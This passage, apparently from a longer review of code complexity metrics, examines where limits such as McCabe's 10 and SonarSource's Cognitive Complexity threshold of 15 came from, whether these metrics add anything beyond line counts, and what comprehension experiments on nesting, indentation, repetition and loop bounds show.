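Even cyclomatic complexity, the simpler metric, has no single counting rule in practice. SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics*, the documentation for its SonarQube checker, lists separate rules for each language. In Java, each `case` in a switch adds a point but the final `default` does not, while in C and C++ both do. Statements that raise and handle errors add points in JavaScript but not in Java. A limit of 10 is therefore stricter in some languages than in others.

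### Where the limits came from

McCabe's limit of 10 came from experience on working projects. Programmers calculated the complexity of each module as they wrote it, and had to split or rewrite any module that scored above 10. He called the figure "reasonable, but not magical". His evidence that high scores meant trouble included 24 Fortran subroutines from a large graphics system, ten of which scored from 16 to 64. The project's members had chosen these subroutines because they were troublesome, and their ranking by reliability closely matched the ranking by complexity. But McCabe reported neither their lengths nor the scores of trouble-free subroutines from the same system, so the comparison cannot show that trouble starts at 10, or that branches rather than length caused it.

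SonarSource's default limit for Cognitive Complexity is 15 in most languages. When a user asked why in *S3776*, a SonarSource forum thread named after the rule's number, Campbell replied that there was no scientific formula. SonarSource started with 10, the limit used for cyclomatic complexity, but this produced too many warnings when it ran the rule on many open-source projects. The company then raised the limit until the results looked more comfortable, stopping at 15. The same procedure gave 25 for C, C++ and Objective-C.

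Borrowing the 10 was questionable because the two metrics use different scales. Nine decisions have a cyclomatic complexity of 10 whether they are side by side or nested inside one another, but their Cognitive Complexity is 9 in the first case and 45 in the second. Raising the limit until the warnings seemed reasonable resembles the way Chowdhury and colleagues arrived at 24 lines. Both limits reflect how programmers already write, not tests of what readers can understand. The higher figure for C might mean that C programmers write more tangled code or that they can cope with more tangled code, and the procedure cannot show which.

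Other tools have chosen their own numbers:

- PMD's *Index of code metrics* describes a checker that reports methods with a Cognitive Complexity of 15 or more. A method that scores exactly 15 fails there but passes SonarSource's rule, which warns only above 15.
- LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, a rule for C and C++, has a default of 25.
- ESLint's *complexity*, a rule for JavaScript, allows a cyclomatic complexity of 20, twice McCabe's limit.

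Any single cut-off can also produce more warnings when programmers improve their code. Nicola, in *Could you please split rule Cognitive Complexity into several levels of severity*, complained to SonarSource that breaking up a method with a score above 200 can leave dozens of methods with scores of 16 or 17, which replaces one critical warning with dozens even though the code is better. Nicola proposed several grades of warning, which would suit this metric because its designer doesn't claim there is a sharp boundary between readable and unreadable code.

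### What programmers' acceptance shows

In the white paper on Cognitive Complexity, Campbell supports the metric mainly by giving examples and calling their relative difficulty intuitively obvious. Shepperd had already objected to this kind of argument for cyclomatic complexity and its variants, because programmers don't need a metric if their intuition about complexity is reliable, and unreliable intuition can't validate one. The objection is a little too strong, since a metric that reproduced expert judgement could be used to check millions of functions that no expert has time to read. But somebody would first have to collect those judgements and compare them with the metric's scores.

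In a 2018 paper, Campbell surveyed open-source projects that used SonarSource's online checker. Lavazza and colleagues report that the survey covered 22 projects and counted a team as accepting the metric if it fixed the code that the checker had flagged. The acceptance rate was about 77 per cent, which would be 17 of the 22 projects. Lavazza and colleagues describe this as a share of developers, but Campbell measured acceptance by project.

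The result shows that most of these teams thought the warnings worth acting on. This matters to a company selling a checker, because programmers ignore rules they find absurd. The result does not show that the flagged code was harder to understand than other code, or that the fix made it easier, because a team may rewrite a function just to clear a warning. The teams had also chosen to use the checker, so they may have been more willing than most to follow its advice. Without a comparison with warnings about length or cyclomatic complexity on the same projects, we cannot tell whether teams would have accepted a simpler rule as readily.

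### Do the metrics measure anything besides length?

In a report on the Ruby testing tool RSpec, the code-grading service Code Climate set limits of 25 lines and a Cognitive Complexity of 5 per method. One method, `parser`, exceeded both, with 200 lines and a score of 47. The line limit alone would have caught it. Complexity scores tend to rise with length, so the same may be true of many functions that complexity metrics flag.

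Shepperd reviewed the studies that tested cyclomatic complexity against errors, development time and programmers' recall of code. Their clearest result was a strong relationship between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code. In over a third of the studies, a plain line count did better than cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe had proposed as its replacement. Shepperd concluded that for a large class of software, cyclomatic complexity is no more than a stand-in for length.

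One exception was a study by Henry and colleagues, which found a strong correlation between complexity and errors in 165 Unix procedures. Shepperd suspected that they had left out the error-free procedures, which may have exaggerated the result. Many of the studies also used a correlation measure designed for evenly spread data, but most error counts are near zero and a few are very high. A few huge modules with many errors can therefore produce a high correlation almost by themselves.

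Shepperd's conclusion applies only to some software because programs differ in how often they make decisions. An operating system makes decisions throughout its code, so its longer procedures contain more of them, and complexity rises closely with length. A program that does long calculations may have many lines but few decisions, so its complexity can be low even when it is long. Henry and colleagues had suggested this distinction, and Shepperd thought it might explain why the studies disagreed so much.

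Adding up complexity scores makes their connection with length look stronger. SonarSource calculates a project's cyclomatic complexity by adding the scores of its functions, each of which is at least 1. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions of 50 lines, each equally likely to contain any number of decisions from 0 to 20. The functions then score from 1 to 21 despite having the same length. But high and low scores cancel out in the total, which will usually be within about 2 per cent of 11,000. A project with 2,000 such functions will total about 22,000. Lines and complexity would therefore be almost perfectly correlated across projects of different sizes, even though length does not predict the score of any single function here. A strong correlation between totals for files or projects does not prove that the metric is redundant for individual functions, the level at which teams apply their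 limits.

Campbell agrees that cyclomatic complexity is of little use above the level of a single method, and claims that Cognitive Complexity solves the problem. It solves part of it by dropping the one point that cyclomatic complexity gives every function. A class with 30 methods that only read or set a value has a total cyclomatic complexity of 30 but a total Cognitive Complexity of 0. High and low scores still average out across a large project, however, so the total Cognitive Complexity of two large projects written in a similar style will mostly reflect how much code they contain.

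### Allowing for length

To find out whether a complexity metric adds anything to counting lines, a researcher has to compare its correlation with defects to the correlation that length alone would produce. Suppose that, across a project's functions, length has a correlation of 0.85 with complexity and 0.6 with the number of defects. If complexity were related to defects only through length, its correlation with defects would be about 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.5 and ignored length might conclude that complexity predicts defects, even though length explains the whole result. A correlation of 0.65 would be more than length could account for, and the partial correlation, which is what remains after allowing for length, would be about 0.33.

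This adjustment can also hide a real effect. Branches and loops usually take up lines of their own, so adding decisions makes a function longer. If the decisions cause mistakes, some of those mistakes will appear to come from the length. Records of existing code therefore cannot fully separate the effects of decisions and length. An adjusted correlation near zero means only that the metric doesn't improve predictions once the team has counted lines, and branches could still cause mistakes.

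Some metrics have length built into them. The Maintainability Index, which combines three measures into one score where higher is better, is calculated as follows, according to Lavazza and colleagues:

171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*

Here *V* is the Halstead volume, *C* is the cyclomatic complexity, *L* is the number of lines and ln is the natural logarithm. If a function's lines and volume both double, its index falls by 21.4 × ln 2, or about 14.8 points. Each extra point of cyclomatic complexity lowers it by 0.23, so doubling the length lowers the index as much as adding about 64 decisions. Functions with a poor index are therefore mostly long functions, and so are the ones where a team using the index finds trouble.

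### How much of Cognitive Complexity is new

In *An Extended Study of the Correlation of Cognitive Complexity-related Code Measures* (2022), Lavazza tested whether older metrics could reproduce Cognitive Complexity. The main analysis covered 3,610 methods from nine open-source Java projects, after Lavazza removed methods scoring below 5, for which the metrics agree almost automatically, and the few scoring above 50. Cognitive Complexity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with cyclomatic complexity, 0.72 with lines of code and 0.60 with nesting depth.

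Lavazza then built formulas to predict each method's Cognitive Complexity from the older measures. The best formulas used cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and lines of code, and accounted for 95 per cent of the variation after a logarithmic transformation and the removal of outliers. Their predictions were off by 1.77 points on average, and the average score was 12. A formula with only nesting depth and lines of code accounted for 79 per cent and was off by 3.08 points on average. Lavazza concluded that Cognitive Complexity does not seem to add information beyond a well-chosen set of older measures.

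That is a weaker claim than saying that Cognitive Complexity only measures length, because the best formula also needs nesting depth, which Campbell's third rule counts but line counts and cyclomatic complexity do not. Teams that already track lines, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth gain little from adding Cognitive Complexity, but a team that wants one number may find the combination convenient. The formula's average error of 1.77 points is also large enough to put many methods near a limit of 15 on the wrong side of it. The formula predicts the Cognitive Complexity score, so it cannot show whether that score is a good guide to difficulty, although Lavazza and colleagues found that the score followed readers' performance about as well as the older metrics did.

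A complexity score adds most to a line count when the two disagree. `morning_nested` is shorter than `morning_flat` but has twice the Cognitive Complexity, so any length limit that flags it would also flag `morning_flat`. A team could find such functions by comparing scores among functions of similar length, which picks out the ones whose branching or nesting is unusual for their size. Dividing each score by the number of lines would repeat the problem with defect density, because a three-line function with one branch would rank above a 40-line function with ten.

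## Whether complexity metrics predict how well people understand code

Older metrics can reproduce most of Cognitive Complexity, but that doesn't show whether any of these metrics predicts what readers find hard. To test this, researchers have people read code with known scores and compare the scores with the readers' times, answers or ratings. The published correlations range from near zero to above 0.5, probably in part because some studies used individual readings and others used averages over many readers.

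### A test of 121 metrics

In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested 121 metrics in 2017 on 50 Java methods from ten software systems. Of these metrics, 105 describe the code, 11 its documentation, and five the reader's experience or the popularity of the libraries the code uses. The researchers chose methods of 30 to 70 lines, excluding blank lines and comments, that differed as much as possible on the metrics.

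The 46 participants were 32 bachelor's students, nine postgraduates and five professional developers. Each was asked to read eight methods, and together they produced 324 evaluations. They could open any function a method called and search the web, as they would at work. When ready, they pressed a button to say that they understood the method or that they could not. If they claimed to understand it, the method disappeared and they answered three questions about it, such as what one of the called functions does.

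The researchers used four measures: whether readers thought they understood the code, how long they took to decide that they did, how many questions they answered correctly, and a score combining correctness with speed. They included times only when readers said they understood the code, which excluded attempts where the reader gave up.

Scalabrino and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the metric and the measure put a pair of readings in the same order. A value of 0 means that the orders match for half the pairs. After the researchers removed metrics that nearly duplicated others, 50 of the remaining 74 had no correlation as large as 0.1 with any of the four measures. The strongest correlation was −0.18, between the combined score and a metric of how irregularly conditions are spread through a method. Someone using that metric to guess which of two readings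 went worse would be right about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Length had no correlation with any measure, but the methods differed by at most 40 lines, which made a relationship hard to detect.

Programmers with more experience took slightly longer before saying they understood the code, with a correlation of 0.16. Experience did not correlate with the combined score, so in this sample it predicted comprehension no better than the code metrics did.

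Scalabrino and colleagues called the outcome a negative result, and for practical purposes it is. But the weak correlations are probably not all due to chance. Comparing 74 metrics with four measures gives 296 correlations, and 43 of them were past 0.1. If the readings were independent, chance would produce only a few that large. They were not independent, since each person read several methods and several people read each method, so chance could account for more than a few. Even so, there may be a faint signal that no single metric captures well.

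Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the same data to test whether combinations of metrics could predict understanding. They used LASSO regression, which gives each metric a weight and cuts the weights of the less useful ones to zero. Their model was slightly better than chance at distinguishing code that people understood from code they didn't, and they concluded that a useful metric might be possible with more data.

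Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) then enlarged their study to 63 participants and 444 evaluations. Again, none of the 121 metrics captured understanding by itself. Combining metrics improved the predictions, but not enough to make them useful in practice. Some later papers list all 63 participants as professionals, but at most 22 could have been, because only five of the 46 participants in the original study were.

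An example from the 2017 paper suggests why such metrics predict understanding poorly. Four lines of Java create a web client, look up the cookies for an address, write them to a log and attach them to a request. The code has no branches, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1 and its Cognitive Complexity is 0, and its names are clear. Yet a reader who doesn't know the library cannot tell whether the lookup might return nothing or raise an error. Code that scores badly can also be easy to understand. A method from Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, builds a panel with an OK and a Cancel button. It scored only 0.14 out of 1 on a readability model. But most programmers already know what those buttons do, and everyone who read the method said they understood it and, on average, did well on the questions.

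### Pooling ten experiments

Cognitive Complexity was too new to be among the 121 metrics. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) tested it in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, using data from earlier experiments on understanding code. They found 56 relevant papers and could use the data from ten studies, which supplied 427 code snippets and about 24,000 evaluations by readers. They calculated the Cognitive Complexity of each snippet and averaged each measure of understanding over the people who had read it. They then correlated the scores with the averages within each study and pooled the results.

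If Cognitive Complexity tracks difficulty, it should correlate positively with time and negatively with correct answers and ratings of ease. The last column of the table converts each pooled correlation into an approximate success rate, which is how often the higher-scoring of two snippets would be the harder one. The conversion is only a rough guide because it assumes that scores and measures follow bell-shaped distributions.

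| Measure | Studies | Snippets | Range across studies | Pooled correlation | Pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | −0.03 to 0.94 | 0.54 | 68% |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.52 to 0.57 | −0.13 | 54% |
| Rating of ease | 4 | 203 | −0.57 to −0.04 | −0.29 | 59% |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | −0.10 to 0.68 | 0.40 | 63% |

Muñoz Barón and colleagues concluded that Cognitive Complexity is the first validated metric based only on code to reflect at least some aspects of understandability. Its correlation with comprehension time was 0.54, which they contrasted with the enlarged study by Scalabrino's team, where only one of 121 metrics had even a weak correlation with time (0.11).

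That comparison is uneven because the 2017 study correlated metrics with individual readings, which vary a great deal from person to person, while the pooled analysis averaged those differences away. Suppose differences between methods account for a tenth of the variation in reading times, and chance and differences between readers account for the rest. A metric that correlates at 0.6 with the methods' true average times would then correlate at only 0.19 with individual times. Averaging the times of 20 readers per method would raise the correlation to 0.50. The scales also differ, because Muñoz Barón and colleagues converted Kendall correlations to the more common Pearson scale, where a Kendall value of 0.18 becomes about 0.28.

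Both results can therefore be right. A complexity score may help predict how long people take to read code on average, and still be almost no help in predicting whether a particular colleague will understand a particular function.

### What the pooled numbers mean

The figure of 0.54 estimates the average across studies whose true correlations may differ. In at least one study, Cognitive Complexity had no relation to time, and in another it correlated with time almost perfectly. Some of that spread is noise, because one study had only six snippets, and with six points, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation above 0.8 or below -0.8 about one time in 20. But the studies also used different code, readers and tasks, so a team cannot assume that 0.54 holds for its own code.

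Time is the most useful of the four measures here, because the time students took to predict an output agreed most closely with the engineers' ranking of difficulty collected by Arvan and colleagues. Four of the nine timing studies in the pooled data also asked people to predict outputs, and those four supplied 201 of the 327 snippets. This may favour metrics that count branches and loops, because a reader has to step through them to work out an output. Reviewers need both to trace code and to explain what it does. In Kasto and Whalley's analysis of a first-year Java exam, described by Muñoz Barón and colleagues, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were significantly correlated with students' marks for tracing code by hand, but not with their marks for explaining in plain English what code does.

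Correctness had little relation to Cognitive Complexity. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for difficulty by taking longer, which would affect their times but not their answers. Readers may also make mistakes over things that the metric ignores. Lavazza and colleagues summarise the ten original experiments, most of which were designed to answer other questions. One, by Dolado and colleagues, tested expressions such as `i++`, which use a number and change it in the same step. These expressions made readers perform worse but don't raise the Cognitive Complexity score. Another, by Hofmeister and colleagues, found that developers located defects 19 per cent faster when names were full words instead of letters or abbreviations, but the choice of names doesn't affect the score either.

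In all four studies, readers rated higher-scoring code as harder. Campbell claims that the relative difficulty of her examples is intuitively obvious, but the relationship is weaker than that would suggest. However, almost half of the rated snippets come from one study by Buse and Weimer, in which each snippet was only three simple statements long and so had little control flow to judge.

The combined measure should carry the least weight. Muñoz Barón and colleagues divided each snippet's reading time by the longest in the study, then multiplied the result by one minus the ratio of the snippet's correctness to the highest correctness in the study. The snippet with the most correct answers therefore scores zero, however long people spent on it. If everyone answered every question about two snippets correctly, taking ten seconds on one and two minutes on the other, the formula would rate them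 as equally easy. Feitelson's warning against merging time and correctness applies here.

None of these correlations controls for length, so some of the 0.54 may just reflect the number of lines. Researchers need to test other metrics on the same snippets to find out how much Cognitive Complexity adds.

### Older metrics on the same snippets

To make that comparison, Lavazza and colleagues added line counts, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth to the pooled data and, for five of the ten studies, Halstead's measures and the Maintainability Index. For each metric, they fitted a model to all but one of a study's snippets, used it to predict the readers' average result on the snippet left out, and repeated this for every snippet. They expressed the typical error as a percentage of the study's average so that they could compare errors measured in seconds, ratings and correct answers.

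In 23 of 29 comparisons, there was a negligible difference between how well Cognitive Complexity and cyclomatic complexity predicted understanding. Cognitive Complexity did better in four and cyclomatic complexity in two. The difference between Cognitive Complexity and line counts was negligible in 20 of the 29, with Cognitive Complexity doing better in four and line counts in five. Models that combined several metrics were about as accurate without Cognitive Complexity as with it.

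Lavazza and colleagues report that Cognitive Complexity predicted reading time better than every rival metric, by more than a negligible margin, in only one of 13 models. In that model, which used one of two tasks from Dolado's experiment, the typical error was 13 per cent for Cognitive Complexity, 19 per cent for nesting depth, 22 per cent for cyclomatic complexity and 66 per cent for line counts. The one-in-13 figure understates Cognitive Complexity's performance because it excludes negligible wins. With those included, it had the lowest average error in six models, compared with about three expected by chance if all the metrics were equally good. Several of these models share the same snippets and readers, so six is weak evidence of an advantage, and most of the wins were too small to matter to a team choosing a metric.

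Predictions often had large errors, whichever metric they were based on. With Cognitive Complexity, predictions of reading time for Scalabrino's 50 methods were off by 50 per cent of the average time. Predictions of ratings had much smaller errors, of 9 to 22 per cent, but that doesn't prove that the metrics are informative. When readers give most snippets similar ratings, guessing the average for every snippet also produces small errors.

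Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested whether Cognitive Complexity is related to comprehension, and Lavazza and colleagues compared it with existing metrics. On this evidence, it is related to reading time, but so are the metrics it was meant to replace. SonarSource introduced it as a more accurate guide to difficulty than cyclomatic complexity. The pooled data don't support that claim, but they don't rule it out either, because the two metrics differ most on deeply nested code and long switch statements, and small snippets have little room for either.

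### Repairing real defects

Most of the pooled experiments used short pieces of code and artificial tasks. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023) used a task closer to maintenance work. It took 32 methods from two open-source Java libraries that process JSON data. Each method contained a real defect that the libraries' programmers had since fixed. Three master's students had to find and repair the defects in two four-hour sessions, using automatic tests to check whether they had succeeded.

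The students had no time limit and repaired every method they were assigned, so their results could differ only in how long they took to reach a correct repair. This avoids the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The repairs were trivial, so the students spent nearly all their time understanding the code well enough to find the fault.

Models using a single metric predicted repair times with an average error of between 26.9 and 31.9 per cent. Cyclomatic complexity did best, with a typical error of 7.6 minutes on tasks that took about 28 minutes on average. Cognitive Complexity did slightly worse. In a random comparison, its error would be the larger about 57 times in 100. Adding more metrics to the model did not improve it. Predictions this imprecise are tolerable for planning a week of maintenance, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, but they are a poor basis for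 rejecting one function and accepting another with a slightly lower score.

Lavazza and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to differences between people, since code that is hard for one person may be easy for another, but their data point more towards the code. They chose students with similar training, and when more than one student repaired the same method, their times were usually close. One method took three students 26, 29 and 32 minutes. If different readers need about the same time and the metrics' predictions are still off by 30 per cent, the metrics probably leave out something about the code or the task, such as how well hidden the defect is or how much the reader must know about the functions being called.

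The experiment had only three participants, all from the same degree programme, so it cannot establish how much readers differ in general. Its 32 methods are also too few to separate metrics whose errors are within five percentage points of one another. Predictions for realistic methods were no better than many of those for short snippets, which suggests that toy examples are not the only reason for moderate accuracy.

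### Signals from the brain

Brain scans might directly show the effort of reading code, whereas the time readers take and the answers they give record its outcome. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in the brain's blood supply while a person performs a task. According to a summary by Lavazza and colleagues, an earlier fMRI study by Siegmund and colleagues found that understanding code activated regions involved in working memory, attention and language. This result shows what kinds of mental work are involved, but not which features of code make that work harder.

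Peitek and colleagues studied that second question using 12 snippets. Activity in some brain regions drops when people concentrate, so the researchers treated a larger drop as a sign of more concentration and compared it with four metrics. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, readers concentrated more on code with higher Halstead scores and DepDegree. DepDegree counts how often one step in a program relies on a value set by another. In the parcel function, for example, `cost = cost + 10` relies on the earlier `cost = 5`. The number of lines had the weakest relationship with concentration, and readers concentrated less on code with higher cyclomatic complexity, the opposite of what one would expect.

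When Muñoz Barón and colleagues added Cognitive Complexity to the comparison, its correlations with activity in three brain regions ranged from −0.20 to 0.20 and averaged zero. This is very weak evidence that the metric is unrelated to mental effort. The researchers averaged over readers, so the analysis has only 12 data points however many people they scanned. With so few points, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.57. The same uncertainty applies to the more promising results for DepDegree, and Peitek and colleagues warned that they had not designed the snippets to test metrics.

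DepDegree is still an interesting candidate because it measures how operations depend on values set earlier, which branch counts and nesting depth miss. Even in code that runs straight from top to bottom, a reader may have to remember where each value came from.

### From a correlation to a limit

To set a complexity limit, a team needs to know how well people understand code that scores near it, not just whether harder code tends to score higher. The pooled data include almost no code near the limit. The median snippet had nine lines, excluding blank lines and comments, and scored 2 on both cyclomatic complexity and Cognitive Complexity. In seven of the ten studies, no snippet scored above 10 on Cognitive Complexity.

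SonarSource's default rule flags code with a Cognitive Complexity score above 15. Only two of the studies included any such code, and in one of those the highest score was 16. Almost all the evidence about flagged code therefore comes from Scalabrino's study of 50 methods, whose scores went up to 46, though half scored below 8. Cognitive Complexity predicted reading times for these methods with an error of 50 per cent.

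If reading time started at 20 seconds and rose by five seconds for each point of Cognitive Complexity up to 8, most of these experiments would show a strong correlation. Beyond 8, the time might keep rising at the same rate. A function that scores 16 would then take ten seconds longer to read than one that scores 14, and 15 would be no more special than 9 or 21. Reading time might instead rise sharply at some point because readers lose track, or level off because they stop following every branch and guess. Data from snippets that score 8 or less would look the same in all three cases.

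Muñoz Barón and colleagues don't recommend a limit for Cognitive Complexity, but advise programmers to keep it as low as possible until someone finds a meaningful one. That advice goes further than their evidence, because they compared different snippets, and nobody lowered the score of a piece of code and timed readers again. An edit that lowers the score, such as moving the `while` loop out of `morning_nested`, may not make the code easier to follow.

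The approach El-Emam and colleagues used to study defects could settle whether there is a complexity limit. Researchers would collect reading times for many methods of similar length, with complexity scores well below and well above 15, and check whether a curve with a bend fits the data better than a steady rise.

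## What happens when nesting, layout and repetition are changed

Some researchers have tested the effect of an edit directly by writing the same logic in several ways and asking readers the same question about each version.

### One question in three forms

Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson, in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, gave 220 professional developers short programs, most of which check whether a number lies in any of several ranges. The developers worked on a website designed as a game, with a countdown of 60 or 90 seconds for each program, and typed what the program would print. Each received between 11 and 15 of the 40 programs. To compare times, the researchers used people who had answered both versions correctly. In Python, three of the versions would look like this:

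```python
# Single condition
if n > 0 and n < 10 or n > 20 and n < 30 or n > 40 and n < 50:
    print(1)
else:
    print(2)

# Chain of ifs
if n > 40:
    if n < 50:
        print(1)
    else:
        print(2)
elif n > 20:
    if n < 30:
        print(3)
    else:
        print(4)
# ...and so on for the range 0 to 10

# Loop
for i in range(3):
    if n > 20 * i and n < 20 * i + 10:
        print(1)
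```

The scores in this table follow McCabe's and Campbell's counting rules, and the times are averages for correct answers.

| Version | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity | Time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single condition | 7 | 7 | 19 s | 8.2% |
| Chain of ifs | 7 | 13 | 17 to 18 s | 17.5% |
| Loop | about 4 | about 4 | 47 s | 32.5% |

The loop scores as the simplest version on both metrics, but readers took about two and a half times as long on it as on the chain of ifs. The metrics count the loop's text once, while a reader working out the output has to go through it up to three times, with new limits to work out on each pass. Adding a few points for every loop would not make the scores match the effort, because the effort depends on the number of passes and what happens in each.

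Ajami and colleagues also tested a loop that looked up the ends of the ranges in a stored list. Readers answered in about 35 seconds, faster than with the arithmetic loop, but 45 per cent of their answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that readers took care over the arithmetic because they could see it was hard, while the list looked easy. Only 40 people tried each loop, so the differences between the two are small enough to be due to chance.

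The task probably exaggerates the difficulty of loops. A reviewer who only needs to know what the code is for might recognise "check each range in turn" more quickly in the loop than in 21 lines of branches. But a reviewer looking for a wrong boundary would have to do much the same calculation as the participants.

In the original layout, the chain of ifs takes 21 lines and the single condition takes five. Readers were no slower on the chain, but they gave twice as many wrong answers to it. Ajami and colleagues tested only whether the single condition caused more errors, so their test could not detect the reverse. A test in the other direction would have given a probability of about one in a thousand of seeing such a gap by chance alone.

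Guessing may explain the gap better than difficulty does. The single condition prints one of two numbers, while the chain prints one of seven. If a fifth of readers lost track and picked one of the possible outputs at random, about 10 per cent of all answers would be wrong for the single condition and 17 per cent for the chain. The observed error rates are close to these, so the two versions may have confused the same share of readers.

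### Deeper nesting

The chain of ifs tests the ranges one after another, so it has only two levels. Ajami and colleagues compared it with a version that splits the number line in two, then splits each part again, nesting deeper with each test. The 63 developers who answered both correctly took 16.7 seconds on the chain and 20.8 seconds, or 25 per cent longer, on the more deeply nested version. Another nested version, which checks the outer limits first and then the gaps, took 20 per cent longer than the chain. The error rate was 17.5 per cent for the chain and 25 per cent for the version that keeps splitting, but that difference could be due to chance.

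Nesting inside a condition had a clearer effect on errors. When the researchers wrote the splitting logic as a single condition with nested brackets, readers took 20 per cent longer than with the plain single condition, and wrong answers rose from 8.2 to 25.4 per cent. Both versions print one of two numbers, so guessing cannot explain the difference. A limit on nesting depth would not catch the harder version, because it counts only control structures and each version has a single `if`.

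Part of the effect may come from the order of the numbers. The plain versions go through the ranges in sequence, while the splitting version starts in the middle and jumps about. Removing nesting from real code may not bring the same benefit if the original order was already natural. Johnson, Lubo and colleagues (2019) tested the advice to reduce nesting in *An Empirical Study Assessing Source Code Readability in Comprehension* and also found that deeper nesting was harder for readers, which makes it less likely that the order of the numbers alone explains the result.

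Developers with more experience did not do clearly better in Ajami's experiment. The researchers suggest that the programs were too simple to show a difference. In practically every comparison, some people were much faster on the version that slowed most readers down. Only 158 of the 220 participants reached the end, and those who made more mistakes were more likely to drop out, so the averages lean towards the better readers.

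### Indentation and what readers can skip

Nested code is easier to follow when its layout shows where each block ends. Indentation, the blank space at the start of a line, shows which block the line belongs to. Python requires it, but Java marks blocks with curly brackets, so removing the indentation from a Java program doesn't change what the program does.

In *Indentation in Source Code*, Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues asked ten students and ten professional developers to work out what 12 Java programs would print. Each program had 48 lines, mostly simple branches and print statements, and half of the programs had no indentation. Participants took an average of 48 seconds to reach a correct answer with indentation and 134 seconds without it, an increase of 179 per cent. Students and professionals did not differ clearly.

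The benefit of indentation depended on how much of the program a reader could skip. If an outer condition is false, nothing inside its block will run, and indentation shows the reader where to continue. Readers of indented code took 60 seconds when they had to check every branch and 39 seconds when they could skip whole blocks. Readers of unindented code took about 145 seconds in both cases, because they had to search for the end of each block before they could skip it.

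The experimenters timed people by hand and kept the clock running after a wrong answer, so the 179 per cent includes the time people spent correcting mistakes. A follow-up experiment measured the time to the first answer, right or wrong. Its 27 participants each read 90 computer-generated programs of 29 lines. They took 113 per cent longer without indentation and got 17 per cent of answers wrong, compared with 3 per cent with indentation. The slowdown was 75 per cent when the blocks that readers could skip contained no further branches, and 145 per cent when they contained two.

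Most earlier experiments on indentation found little or no benefit. Morzeck and colleagues list 12, of which four reported one. Bauer and colleagues repeated one of those four with Java code and an eye tracker in *Indentation Simply a Matter of Style or Support for Program Comprehension* (2019). Their 22 participants worked out the output of programs with different amounts of indentation, which had no detectable effect on comprehension, perceived difficulty or eye movements. The effect might be hard to find in programs like one example in the paper, which calculates a factorial in ten lines and has a single loop containing one line, so there is hardly anything to skip. Morzeck and colleagues add that many earlier experiments used difficult algorithms, and the time needed to understand them could hide a delay caused by the layout.

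The programs in the newer experiments consisted almost entirely of branches. This makes them useful for testing why indentation helps, but not for estimating how much it helps in ordinary software, where Morzeck and colleagues expect a smaller effect. Most teams also have little to gain from the finding because their editors already indent code automatically.

The results on skipping weaken the case against nesting. A nested block lets a reader rule out several lines with one test. If a programmer flattens the block by repeating the outer condition in every inner one, the reader has to check that condition each time. In the parcel function, someone asking about a 5-kilogram parcel can skip the whole weight block of the nested version after one comparison, but has to compare the weight with 20 twice in the flattened version. Nesting is therefore a burden mainly for readers who must consider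 every case at once, such as testers or reviewers checking that the rules are complete.

### Repeated blocks

Complexity scores also rise as much for the tenth copy of a pattern as for the first. Ajami and colleagues describe the opposing idea, that understanding one block can help a reader understand the blocks that repeat it. Jbara and Feitelson tested this idea on long functions built from similar blocks. Readers skimmed the repeated parts, so they read the functions faster than expected from the high complexity scores.

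Suppose a block takes 30 seconds to understand and contains a loop with an `if` inside it, which adds three points of Cognitive Complexity. If each repetition takes 60 per cent as long as the one before, a function with four copies of the block takes 30 + 18 + 10.8 + 6.5, or about 65 seconds. A function with four unrelated blocks of the same structure takes 120 seconds, but both functions score 12. With *n* copies, the total time in seconds is 30 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.6), which never exceeds 75, while the score rises by three points per copy.

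Choosing better point values for loops and branches cannot remove this problem, because any metric that adds up fixed points for each structure gives the repetitive function and the varied one the same total. To distinguish them, the metric would have to compare each block with the ones before it and give fewer points to repeats. Campbell's metric reduces the points for repetition in one special case, by giving a whole switch statement a single point, but it does not do so for a series of near-identical `if` statements.

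Ajami's range programs suggest something similar on a small scale. Going from two ranges to three raises the cyclomatic complexity of the single condition by 40 per cent, from 5 to 7. Averaged over all the ways of writing the check, readers took 16.5 per cent longer with three ranges than with two. Adding a fourth range made no statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than an experiment on long functions, because every reading time includes the time spent finding the question and typing the answer, however many ranges there are.

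Repetition probably makes a function quicker to understand, but that does not make it quicker to check, because readers who skim repeated code can miss mistakes. If 11 of the 12 delivery zones in the earlier switch statement have the right price and the ninth has a copying mistake, a reader who skims after the third zone will finish quickly and miss it. Reading times do not show such misses, and few experiments could detect them. Oliveira and colleagues found that studies comparing different ways of writing the same code often asked people to trace a program, but rarely asked them to relate similar pieces of code to one another.

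### Small patterns that cause mistakes

In Ajami's experiment, readers made more errors when loops had unusual starting or stopping points. A programmer normally goes through a list of *n* items with `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)`, which starts at item 0 because many languages count from zero. Changing the 0 to 1 skips the first item. Readers took about 15 seconds with either usual or unusual limits, but wrong answers rose from 22.5 to 38.5 per cent with the unusual ones. The loop that skipped both the first and last items had the highest error rate. Readers took 27 per cent longer on loops that counted down instead of up. None of these changes alters the code's length, nesting or complexity score.

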